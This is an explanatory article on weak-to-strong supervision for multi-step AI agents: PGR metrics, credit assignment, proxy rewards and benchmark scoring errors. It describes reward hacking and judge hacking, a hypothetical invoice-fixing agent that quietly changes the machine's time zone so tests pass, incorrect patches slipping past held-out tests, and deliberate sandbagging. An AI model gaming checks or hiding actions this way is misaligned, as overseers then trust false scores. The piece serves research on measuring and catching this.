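# Weak-to-strong supervision in reinforcement learning and agentic multi-step tasks

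## What weak-to-strong supervision is, and what changes when the task has many steps

In weak-to-strong supervision, a less capable AI system, or a person who could not do the work unaided, trains or judges a more capable AI system. It is a topic in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Developers steer language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training then makes the preferred kinds of output more likely. RLHF works well when the raters can tell good work from bad, but it is much less clear what happens when they cannot. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human rater could reliably say whether such code does what the user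 wanted or is safe to run.

The problem is hard to study in advance because people who cannot check a system's work also cannot measure how well they supervised it. Researchers therefore use a small model in place of the human and a larger model in place of the system that is more capable than its overseers. The researchers know the right answers but keep them out of the larger model's training. The less capable party, whether model or person, is the weak supervisor, and the more capable model, when it acts over several steps, is the strong agent.

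### The 2023 experiments

The standard version of this substitute comes from Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. They split a dataset in half and fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the correct answers to the first half. The small model then labelled the second half, with some mistakes, and they fine-tuned a large model on those labels. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on correct answers and used its score as the ceiling. They reported the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the fraction of the gap between the small model's score and the ceiling that the large model closed when trained on the small model's labels. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

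The large model is trained to reproduce its teacher's labels, so it is not obvious that it should end up better than the teacher. The argument that it can is that a large pretrained model already has the relevant ability, so the labels only have to indicate which task to perform. On this view, training draws out an existing ability (elicitation) rather than teaching a new one, and theoretical work such as *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still starts from that interpretation.

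The experiments covered three types of task. On 22 language-classification datasets, converted to yes-or-no questions, strong models recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest often recovered over half. Adding a training term that rewarded the strong model for confidence in its own predictions raised the median recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent when supervisor and student differed most in size. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Strong models recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors and more than 40 per cent when the two models were close in size, but recovery fell as the strong model grew. Chess puzzles usually take several moves to solve, but the models had to name only the first.

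The third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. The strong models usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent. Extra training on the text of the dialogues helped, and combining it with stopping when accuracy on the correct answers peaked raised recovery to 30–40 per cent. However, stopping at that point requires the correct answers, which a real weak supervisor lacks. The poor result is especially important because the reward model supplies the score in RLHF.

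Burns and colleagues gave two reasons their results might be too optimistic. Human text in the pretraining data may already have shown the strong models how to do many of the tasks. Future models may also predict human judgements very well, and so copy human errors more faithfully than a large model copies a small model's errors. To test the extreme case, the team wrote the weak label into each question, which made copying trivial, and average recovery fell to roughly zero. Random errors of the same frequency did far less harm, because the strong model could not learn them. The harm from a weak supervisor's errors therefore depends on whether the stronger model can predict them, as well as on how often they occur.

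In RLHF, developers first train a reward model and then train the assistant to score highly on it. Burns and colleagues deliberately did only the first step, with accuracy as the goal. They left for future work whether a policy could be safely trained against the resulting reward model.

### Reinforcement learning, with a bug to fix

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error, as *Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction explains. For example, a language model with access to a terminal might receive a report that a billing program prints some invoices with yesterday's date. Over 40 actions, the model searches the files, runs the tests, edits some code, runs the tests again and submits a patch. Forty actions is an ordinary number. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a project that trains coding agents, most solved attempts took 20 to 60 turns, and harder tasks run longer.

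The state is the complete condition of the agent's surroundings, here every file, setting and running process on the machine. An observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as the printout of the last command. An action is whatever the agent does next, and the policy is the rule, here the language model itself, that chooses the action. The whole record of observations, actions and results in order is a trajectory, written τ. A reward *r<sub>t</sub>* is a number attached to step *t*, and the return is their sum:

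R(τ) = r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>40</sub>

Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return it can expect on average, over all the trajectories it might produce.

The timing of rewards within the trajectory matters a lot. With an outcome reward, the first 39 actions earn nothing, and the last earns 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives the example of DeepSWE, a coding agent trained with rewards only for verified task completion. With a step reward, each action gets its own score, so the agent might earn some reward for opening the right file and some for writing a test that reproduces the wrong date. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) adds step scores from a model that grades the agent's work against a written rubric.

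Tests written by programmers are a fairly strong check on an agent's work. The weak-to-strong question arises when a small model or a hurried person scores the work instead, and that score serves as a proxy reward. The true score is the best available measure of whether the agent did the task as intended, and the researchers keep it out of training.

### What a single label cannot reveal

An agent's actions affect the situations it faces next, whereas the strong model's answers in the 2023 design could not change the questions that followed. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analysed what this means for a learner that imitates an expert. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it may make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps, because one mistake can lead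 to situations it was never trained on. With 40 actions and an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 16 mistakes, compared with 0.4 if mistakes did not compound. This is a worst case, though some problems do reach it. Ross and colleagues proposed letting the learner act, having the expert label the situations it reached, and training it again. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T.

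A weak supervisor can supply only half of that remedy, because it can label the new situations but its labels may be wrong. Even in the static setting, reward models trained on weak labels generalize poorly to other datasets. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model of 1.7 billion parameters supervise one of 8 billion on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The larger model beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, but by only 0.52 on a different harmlessness dataset. These margins are small, so no single figure is strong evidence, but Le and colleagues found similarly poor generalization across several datasets and two model families.

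Reinforcement learning changes the attempts a supervisor has to judge as training proceeds. Trajectories grew markedly longer in the second training stage of *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) they became shorter, and the median on one benchmark fell from 150 steps to 98. A supervisor whose accuracy was measured on early attempts is therefore soon judging different ones. Training reinforces the attempts the supervisor scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake, so the policy tends to drift towards cases the supervisor overrates. Taken far enough, this drift becomes reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high proxy reward through behaviour the designers did not want, sometimes through several actions that raise the reward only in combination.

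Another problem is how to spread one score over many actions, which the literature calls credit assignment. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the invoice bug and two succeed. A widely used family of methods compares each attempt with the group average, here 0.25, so a success counts +0.75 and a failure −0.25 before any rescaling. Zhang's (2026) survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, explains that the simplest of these methods give every part of an attempt the same figure, so a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. A pass-or-fail outcome can't distinguish the wrong call from the correct actions, a point *TRCA* (2026) makes formally for long agent tasks.

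Weak supervision makes this worse. If the supervisor wrongly passes one of the six failures, the group average rises to 0.375. All 40 actions in that attempt then receive +0.625 instead of −0.25, the two real successes lose some of their credit, and the remaining failures are penalized more. One wrong verdict has changed the training signal for 320 actions, whereas one wrong label in a single-label study affects only one example.

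Rewarding each step might help, but it is harder for the supervisor. Opening the wrong file at action 5 may be a mistake or a sensible way to rule something out, and often nobody can tell which at the time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaStep* that estimates of a step's value can be unreliable even without a weak judge, because the final return also depends on later actions and on how the environment responds. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods that Zhang examined in full, 32 were designed to cope with the lack of a reliable check on intermediate steps. Many methods use a judge or a learned critic instead, and Zhang treats these scores as proxies until someone has compared them with what happens when the agent acts differently.

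A supervisor may also never see the action that mattered. In the 2023 experiments, the weak model read the same question as the strong one, but the supervisor of the invoice agent may read only the final patch and the test report. Suppose the agent changed the time zone of the test machine at action 23. The tests now pass only on that machine, and the patch doesn't show the change because it lies outside the program's code. The patch looks reasonable and the report is accurate, so the supervisor approves. This is called partial observation, and length can cause it as easily as missing access. In one set-up that Zhang cites, coding agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, which is more than most people would read to grade one repair.

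Even a complete transcript can leave out something decisive. Zhang proves this with a small construction that can be adapted to the invoice agent. In half of the attempts the machine has a stale cache, which the log doesn't record, and the agent happens to clear the cache in exactly those attempts. Every attempt succeeds, and two explanations fit the logs equally well. Perhaps a stale cache would have ruined the repair and clearing a fresh one is harmless, so clearing helps in half of all cases. Or perhaps a stale cache is harmless and clearing a fresh one breaks the program, so clearing hurts in half. A supervisor who has only the log cannot tell whether the action deserves praise or blame, and more logs of the same kind would not help. Somebody would have to restore the machine to its earlier state and try the alternative.

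### Four roles for a weak supervisor

A weak model or person can enter the process at different points, and what can go wrong depends on which.

A demonstrator does the task, and the strong agent learns from the record. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) tried this on three interactive tasks. Strong models that learned from a weak model's trajectories consistently outperformed the weak model and recovered up to 39.4 per cent of the ceiling's performance. But a demonstrator can show only what it can do, and plain imitation tends to keep the student near that level.

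A source of reward scores what the agent does, and training pushes the score up. The source only needs to recognise a good repair of the invoice program, which may be easier than making one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes a small model before and after its own reinforcement learning and uses the difference between the log-probabilities that the two versions assign to an output as the reward. Outputs that the small model learned to favour thus earn a positive reward. This improved larger models that were already better than the small one, which copying the small model would be unlikely to do. However, the policy can learn to exploit any error in the score.

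A critic comments on the agent's work, for example that the patch ignores daylight saving time. The agent then revises the work, or someone else uses the comments to judge it. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) mentions methods that use weak critiques to help generate better answers and filter them. A partly wrong critique can still be useful if the agent can tell which part is wrong, so a critic probably has more room for error than a demonstrator.

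A judge gives a verdict on finished work, such as whether to accept a patch or which of two patches is better. If the verdict isn't used for training, a mistake lets one bad patch through but doesn't change the policy. Once developers train the policy on the verdicts, the judge becomes a source of reward, and the policy starts to move towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Burns and colleagues used their strong reward models only as judges, to compare finished replies, and didn't train a policy against them.

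## Measuring how much of a strong agent's performance weak supervision recovers

Later studies took over the performance gap recovered (PGR) from Burns and colleagues. Written out, as in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the formula is

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here *weak* is the supervisor's score and *student* is the score of the strong model it trained. If the supervisor scores 40, the student 60 and the ceiling model 80, PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on ground truth, and a negative value normally means it scored below its supervisor.

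An agent has no fixed list of answers to mark, so each score becomes an average over trajectories. Write G(τ) for the true score of one trajectory, and J(π) for the average of G(τ) over the test tasks and over the chance variation in how the policy π and its environment behave. Then

PGR = (J(π<sub>student</sub>) − J(π<sub>weak</sub>)) / (J(π<sub>ceiling</sub>) − J(π<sub>weak</sub>))

The formula stays the same, but researchers now have to make several choices that were fixed in the 2023 design. With labelled questions, training on ground truth means fine-tuning on the correct labels. For the agent that repairs the invoice program, it could mean imitating an expert's repairs, learning to prefer the expert's repairs to its own, or reinforcement learning on a thorough set of hidden tests, for a hundred steps or ten thousand. These would probably give different ceilings. A weak demonstrator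 has a score because it does the task, but a weak judge may only ever have read other agents' patches, so researchers would have to make it attempt the repairs itself. Reinforcement learning also produces a long series of policies rather than one, and two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with noticeably different results. Researchers must also choose the unit of performance, because an agent that usually gets a job nearly right scores well on average reward but badly on the share of jobs it completes.

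### Weak agents that explore for a strong one

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) nearly repeated the 2023 design in multi-step tasks, using three text environments. In WebShop, an agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a written request. In ScienceWorld, it does elementary science experiments, such as testing whether something conducts electricity, and in AlfWorld it does household tasks. The weak agent was Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, and the strong agent was Llama-2 with 13 billion.

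The team first fine-tuned the weak agent on expert demonstrations. The weak agent then attempted each training task several times, with varied sampling settings so that the attempts differed, and the environment scored each finished trajectory between 0 and 1. The team merged the trajectories into a tree, where two attempts share a path as long as the agent takes the same action after a similar observation, and the path forks where the actions differ. If one branch from a fork tends to end well and the other badly, the action at the fork is a plausible cause. The tree therefore provides a rough form of credit assignment, which comparing two unrelated trajectories does not.

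The strong agent learned from the tree in one of two ways. In preference training, the team paired a better and a worse continuation of the same beginning and trained the agent to favour the better one. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program repeatedly went down the tree, choosing branches by their average score plus a bonus for those it had seldom visited. After enough passes, it extracted the path with the best average at every fork, and the agent learned to imitate that path. Both methods trained the agent on stored trajectories, so changes in its behaviour could not expose the scorer to unfamiliar cases.

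To set the ceiling, the team fine-tuned the strong agent on expert demonstrations and then trained it to prefer the experts' trajectories to its own. The table gives average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100 and two versions of PGR calculated from them.

| | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong agent, expert demonstrations only | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
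| Strong agent, preference training on the tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong agent, tree search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling model | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| PGR of tree search, against the ceiling model | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| PGR of tree search, against expert demonstrations only | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

On WebShop, for example, the student leads the weak agent by 9.8 points and the ceiling model leads it by 11.2, so the PGR is 0.88. The last row instead uses the strong agent trained only on expert demonstrations as the ceiling. This is defensible because fine-tuning on expert demonstrations is the closest equivalent to how Burns and colleagues used correct labels. The agents behave the same either way, but on WebShop this choice shrinks the denominator from 11.2 to 3.9 points and nearly triples the PGR.

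PGR also depends on the unit used to measure performance. By success rate, PGR against the ceiling model is 1.26 on WebShop, compared with 0.88 by average reward, and 1.41 on ScienceWorld. The two units coincide on AlfWorld, which only awards 0 or 1. The WebShop success rates need some care, because the tree-search agent succeeded on 99 per cent of tasks with an average reward of only 56.9, so success cannot mean buying exactly the right product. Ye and colleagues describe one example in which an agent completed its task successfully with a reward of 0.5.

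The paper's figure of 39.4 per cent does not match its main results, which give the two tree methods a PGR between 0.54 and 1.08. It does match a calculation from ScienceWorld scores, (54.9 − 53.6) / (56.9 − 53.6) = 0.394. Here 53.6 is the strong agent's score after expert demonstrations, and 54.9 appears in a table of parameter settings, apparently as the score of a preference-trained weak-to-strong agent. In the main table, 54.9 is instead the score of a strong agent that learned from its own exploration. If the figure came from this calculation, its baseline is the strong agent, not the weak one, so it isn't a PGR in the usual sense.

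The ScienceWorld PGR above 1 is also fragile. It comes from trees built from six trajectories. With five, the average reward was 57.6, and with seven it was 54.9, which would lower the PGR to 0.87. AlfWorld's unseen test set has 134 tasks, so a single run's success rate has a standard error of about 4 points, which is larger than the 1.5-point difference between the tree-search agent and the ceiling model.

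### Why PGR can exceed 1

The ceiling is the score of one training run, and it may not be the best the strong agent can do. An agent that imitates experts is usually shown one good way to do each task. The tree-search agent learned from many scored attempts at each task, including failures, so it is not very surprising that it outperformed the imitator.

Those scores came from the environment. Ye and colleagues say they achieved the result under "purely weak supervision", but the weak agent supplied only the behaviour, and the true score determined which behaviour the strong agent should copy. In the invoice example, this would be like letting a novice attempt the repair eight times, running the hidden tests on every attempt, and teaching the expert from the attempts that passed. That may be a useful way to train an agent when a reliable test exists, but we learn little from it about cases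 where nobody has such a test, which are the cases that weak-to-strong research is about.

Isolating the effect of weak supervision would require training the same strong agent on the same tree by the same method, once with the environment's scores and once with a weak model's. A third run with the strong agent's own trajectories would separate the benefit of the weak agent's exploration from the benefit of the tree. The closest run in the study trained a strong agent on preference pairs from its own exploration. It scored 52.0, 54.9 and 53.7 in the three environments, below both tree methods each time. Because its pairs did not come from a tree, its lower scores could be due to the lack of a tree or the lack of the weak agent's exploration.

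Matching the number of training steps does not make a direct run a ceiling either. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* compares two ways to train a 7-billion-parameter model. One applies ordinary reinforcement learning to that model. The other applies the same number of reinforcement-learning steps to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then transfers what it learned to the larger one. The transfer method produced the better large model. Using the direct run as the ceiling would therefore give a PGR above 1, but the more natural reading is that the direct run had not yet reached what the large model could do.

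Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran the kind of control that PGR needs. Wang trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to solve school mathematics problems, using another language model's verdict as the reward, then repeated the training with correct answers as the reward. This is not a weak-to-strong agent experiment, because the policies wrote one solution per problem and most of the judges were larger than the policies. Correct rewards raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (interval 1.3 to 9.6) and the smaller policy's by 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9). Neither policy improved detectably under the judges' rewards, and without the control, the judges would have seemed responsible in both cases. But the smaller policy did not improve detectably with correct rewards either, so the training itself may have been too short or too weak to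 improve it.

A ceiling from a matched recipe can thus be too low, and Wang notes that longer training on correct rewards might still help the smaller policy. This ceiling measures how much performance was lost to the weak reward under that recipe. A ceiling from the best available method, with as much training as it can use, measures how far the agent remains from its potential. Both are worth having, and a study that reports only one should state which. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (ICML 2026) had a ceiling in advance because it took a model of known ability, trained it to underperform on purpose, and tried to restore its original performance.

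### What the strong agent could do before training

PGR compares the student with its supervisor, but a strong agent may already outperform the supervisor before training. Its score then includes ability that did not come from weak supervision. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) provide an example in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, though they do not present it as one. They fine-tuned strong models on worked solutions written by smaller models and scored them by "reasoning gap recovered", which is the PGR formula with the same strong model's performance after reinforcement learning as the ceiling.

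On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the smallest teacher scored 32.2 per cent. The strong model scored 52.0 after learning from it, and 80.2 after reinforcement learning. The formula gives a recovery of 41 per cent. But the strong model had scored 60.2 before any of this, so learning from the teacher had made it 8.2 points worse. Counting from the strong model's own start gives a different measure,

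share of possible gain = (student − start) / (ceiling − start)

and here it comes to −8.2 / 20.0, or −41 per cent.

With a somewhat better teacher, which scored 59.0, the strong model in the same study reached 79.0. This gives the study's best-known figure, a recovery of 94 per cent, which is the same from either baseline because the teacher and student started so close together. However, Yuan and colleagues had kept only the teacher's solutions that ended in the correct answer. With all the solutions, the recovery was 58 per cent. As with the WebShop agents, part of the supervision came from ground truth.

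The main results of Ye and colleagues do not include a score for the strong agent before training. This omission may not matter much for an untuned Llama-2 model, which probably does badly in such environments, but it would matter a great deal for current models, many of which are competent agents before a study begins. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that the starting model matters. Across several model families and three kinds of reasoning problem, success with noisy or proxy rewards depended partly on what the model was like before reinforcement learning.

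### A number taken at the end of training

Weak supervision can help at first and do harm later, even without reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues found that when the strong model was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. Using the correct answers to choose the best checkpoint typically added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modelling. On the language tasks, it added 15 points over the final checkpoint and 10 over the checkpoint chosen using the weak labels.

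In reinforcement learning, the choice of checkpoint can determine whether the measured recovery is positive or negative. One of Wang's policies, with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on rewards from a judge of the same size. Its accuracy started at 61 per cent, rose 3.7 points by step 40, and had fallen to 43 per cent by step 150. With correct rewards, the same policy gained at most 5.5 points and had 65 per cent accuracy at step 150. The judge's reward therefore recovered 67 per cent of the possible gain when the best checkpoints are compared, but about −450 per cent at step 150. (The judge itself solved 60.5 per cent of the problems, so measuring gains from its score, as PGR does, would change little.) Neither recovery figure is very reliable, since 3.7 points is about one standard error on 200 test problems, but the 18-point fall is much larger than that error.

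This run could end with the same score as one that never improved and slowly got worse. If the true score peaks early, the supervision can help, and the problem is knowing when to stop training. If it never rises, stopping earlier will not help, and the supervisor, the training method or the strong agent's starting ability has to change. A study could report PGR at the end of training and at the checkpoint the weak supervisor would have chosen from its own scores. PGR at the checkpoint with the highest true score is a useful upper limit, but not a result the supervisor could have obtained.

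### Small gaps and few runs

Because PGR is a ratio, the same error in the student's score changes it more when the performance gap in the denominator is small. On WebShop, a 2-point error moves PGR by 0.18 against the ceiling model and by 0.51 against expert demonstrations. Small gaps also make results hard to compare. In Yuan and colleagues' tables, one strong model finished 3 points ahead of its teacher on MATH and has a recovery of 187.5 per cent, while another finished 20 points ahead and has a recovery of 94 per cent.

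When the supposed ceiling scores below the weak supervisor, the ratio stops making sense. This happened to the same team on a set of 40 competition problems, where the teacher solved 26 and the ceiling model solved 24, making the denominator minus two. A student that solved 23 had a recovery of 150 per cent, while a better student that solved 25 had a recovery of 50 per cent.

Repeating the runs helps, but repeats are often few because training is expensive. Wang trained the 0.5-billion-parameter policy twice with correct rewards. One run lost 0.8 points and the other gained 5.2. With only one run, the ceiling would have been either slightly below the policy's starting point or clearly above it, depending on the seed.

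How a study combines its runs also affects the result. Suppose the student leads the supervisor by 3 points in each of two runs, while the ceiling model leads the supervisor by 1 point in one run and 9 in the other. The two PGRs are 3.0 and 0.33, which average 1.67, but averaging the leads before dividing gives 0.6. For experiments with several weak models, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the safer method, pairing each weak model with a ceiling model that has the same random seed and averaging accuracies before dividing. The denominator can still be close to zero. If its uncertainty interval includes zero, as it does for Wang's smaller policy when the starting score is the baseline, it is better not to report a ratio.

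### What to report beside PGR

Few PGR figures exist yet for agents that learn multi-step tasks by reinforcement learning on a weak reward. Ye and colleagues trained on stored trajectories, Yuan and colleagues had their students imitate written solutions, and Wang used reinforcement learning but on single answers and without calculating PGR. Future studies of such agents should at least report the raw scores of the weak supervisor, the untrained strong agent, the student and the ceiling model, so that readers can calculate whichever ratio they want and see whether the strong agent got worse. They should also report how the ceiling model was trained and for how long.

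The true score should be plotted over training on the same axis as the proxy reward, because the gap between them provides information that PGR doesn't. In Wang's run with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge accepted 57 per cent of the policy's answers to the test problems at the start and 91 per cent at step 150, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 25 per cent. The gap therefore grew from 24 to 66 points. Anyone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the run was very successful. If the true score had fallen while the proxy reward stayed flat, that would have suggested a different fault, such as unstable training.

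Proxy and true scores do not always share a scale. A judge might grade patches from 1 to 10 while the hidden tests only pass or fail them. A researcher can then set an acceptance threshold before training, keep it fixed, and track the share of failed attempts that the supervisor accepts. For the policy just described, that share rose from about 27 per cent before training to 86 per cent in the last third of training. This measure does not rise merely because the agent is improving, but it depends on the hidden tests correctly identifying failures.

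*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* recommends watching the curves for a training reward that has levelled off while performance on other problems stays flat. More reinforcement learning is then unlikely to help, and the computing power is better used to prepare the model before reinforcement learning. A low PGR at the end of such a run mostly reflects where the strong agent started, and a slightly better weak supervisor might not raise it much.

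## Where the true score of an agent comes from, and how errors in it mislead

PGR compares true scores, which have errors of their own. In studies of agents, a true score may come from a program that inspects the result, experts who read the trajectory, or something the researchers built into the task. These sources differ in cost, the tasks they cover, and whether they tend to pass bad work or fail good work.

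### Checks that a program can run

The easiest way to score an agent is to check the final state of a simulated environment. For a task such as changing a flight booking, a program compares the simulator's database with the one a correct change would have left. Once a developer has written the check, each run takes almost no effort, but the simulator has to record everything that matters. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found that in seven of them a passing result did not reliably mean success. In the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 38 per cent of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final state for them is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38 per cent, while one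 built on GPT-4o scored 35 per cent.

State checks can also reject correct work. OSWorld tests how well agents use a computer, partly on live websites. Some of those sites changed their layout, which made the scoring program underestimate a leading agent's performance on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues recommend accepting every final state that counts as success and checking the parts of the environment that should not have changed. For the invoice agent, the second check could reveal the altered time zone.

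Software benchmarks mostly score an agent by running its code against held-out tests, which the agent does not see. Tests from real projects take little work to obtain, but the original programmers wrote them to check one particular fix. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects, which experts had already screened for this problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 per cent of the tasks had serious flaws. These are about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. In 35.5 per cent of the tasks reviewed, the tests required details that the task description left open, such as a function with one specific name. In another 18.8 per cent, they tested for features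 that the description never mentioned. Because the audit covered only tasks that a strong model tended to fail, it was more likely to find tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark, while panels of five engineers per task judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. A forum post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. The figures differ partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main flaw in 9.4 per cent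 of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1 per cent according to the agent review. Without those tasks, both of OpenAI's estimates fall to between 23 and 25 per cent.

Held-out tests pass bad work more often when someone tries harder to get it past them. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents had passed with incorrect patches on 5.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that a program deliberately searching for such patches found one that passed on 18.4 per cent of sampled tasks in a single attempt, and on 28.5 per cent with repeated attempts.

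Formal proofs are much harder to fake, because a small program checks every logical step. They suit a narrow range of tasks, since somebody first has to express the task in a formal language, which is practical for much of mathematics and for software with an exact specification. Errors tend to be in the formal statement. Lean, a widely used proof checker, certifies that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be what its author meant. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. The findings include statements that are trivially true, which inflate scores, and statements that nobody could prove, which lower them.

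### Experts who grade the work

Experts can judge tasks that no program can score, and they can read the whole trajectory. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six specialists labelled 1,302 trajectories of web agents from the screenshots, the actions and the agents' written reasoning. Where two specialists labelled the same trajectory, they agreed about success 89.3 per cent of the time, so expert labels also contain some error.

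The team then used these labels to test automatic scorers. The experts agreed with 83.8 per cent of the passes given by the benchmarks' own rules (the rules' precision), but the rules passed only 55.9 per cent of the real successes (their recall). One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave it in a full sentence. Twelve language-model judges all had better recall than the rules, but none reached 70 per cent precision. They often accepted the agent's own account of its work. In one case, the agent put a box of cereal in the shopping cart but never bought it, and the judge wrote that it had. These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may well do better.

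Expert grading becomes very expensive as tasks get longer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of API credit and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors reviewed the results as conference submissions. The agents had managed all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly motivated experiments and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, had many of the same faults.

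The graders had spent months on the same question, so they were about as well informed as graders can be. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. In-depth reviews also take days, which is one reason the study covered only two papers. Ordinary peer review takes less work but is noisy. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

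The agents in this study also had an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, so this record is not evidence of good judgement. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires successes as well as failures. A judge that reports no problems can also mislead. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model judge that detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns in conversations with transaction agents. If such a judge reports no failures, its users still know almost nothing about how many there were.

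### Planted answers and interventions

Researchers can also build a task around an answer they already know, for example by putting the date bug into a working invoice program. Scoring then takes little effort and can cover faults that even an expert would miss. But researchers can plant only faults they think of, and these may be easier to find than natural ones. The planted answers can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a model's wrong answers as deliberately false labels, but 16.4 per cent of these labels turned out to be correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had not recognised an equivalent answer.

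An intervention changes one input, keeps the rest fixed, and tests whether the decision changes. To find out whether the invoice agent's success depended on the time zone, a researcher could run the same patch on a machine with the original setting. Intervening on an agent's behaviour requires an environment that can restart from the same state, and usually several runs per condition, because agents behave partly at random. Interventions show what a decision depends on, but this does not always show whether it was right. In one experiment in the survey, a policy had learned to score highly with a model that graded its reasoning step by step. Rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43 per cent of the gain in reward, so much of the gain probably came from wording. The usual weakness of interventions is that they change more than intended, and a clumsy paraphrase here might have damaged the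 reasoning as well as the style. Experiments with MONA, a training method that rewards single steps, use both interventions and held-out tests.

### When scoring errors change PGR

Suppose a scorer wrongly passes a share *f* of failed attempts and wrongly fails a share *g* of successful ones. If *p* is the true success rate, the measured rate has two parts, the successes that pass and the failures that pass:

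measured = (1 − g)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − f − g)p

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same relation. A scorer with these errors overrates weak agents and underrates strong ones. With *f* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.1, for example, the dividing line is a true score of 75 per cent.

PGR is less sensitive to such errors than the raw scores. If *f* and *g* are the same for the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model, subtracting one score from another removes *f*, and dividing one difference by the other removes the factor (1 − f − g). PGR is therefore unchanged as long as *f* and *g* add up to less than 1. The table shows this for true scores of 40, 60 and 80, then gives three cases in which one model's error rate differs from that of the other two.

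| Scoring errors | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 80 | 0.50 |
| f = g = 0.1 for all three | 42 | 58 | 74 | 0.50 |
| The same, but f = 0.4 for the student | 42 | 70 | 74 | 0.88 |
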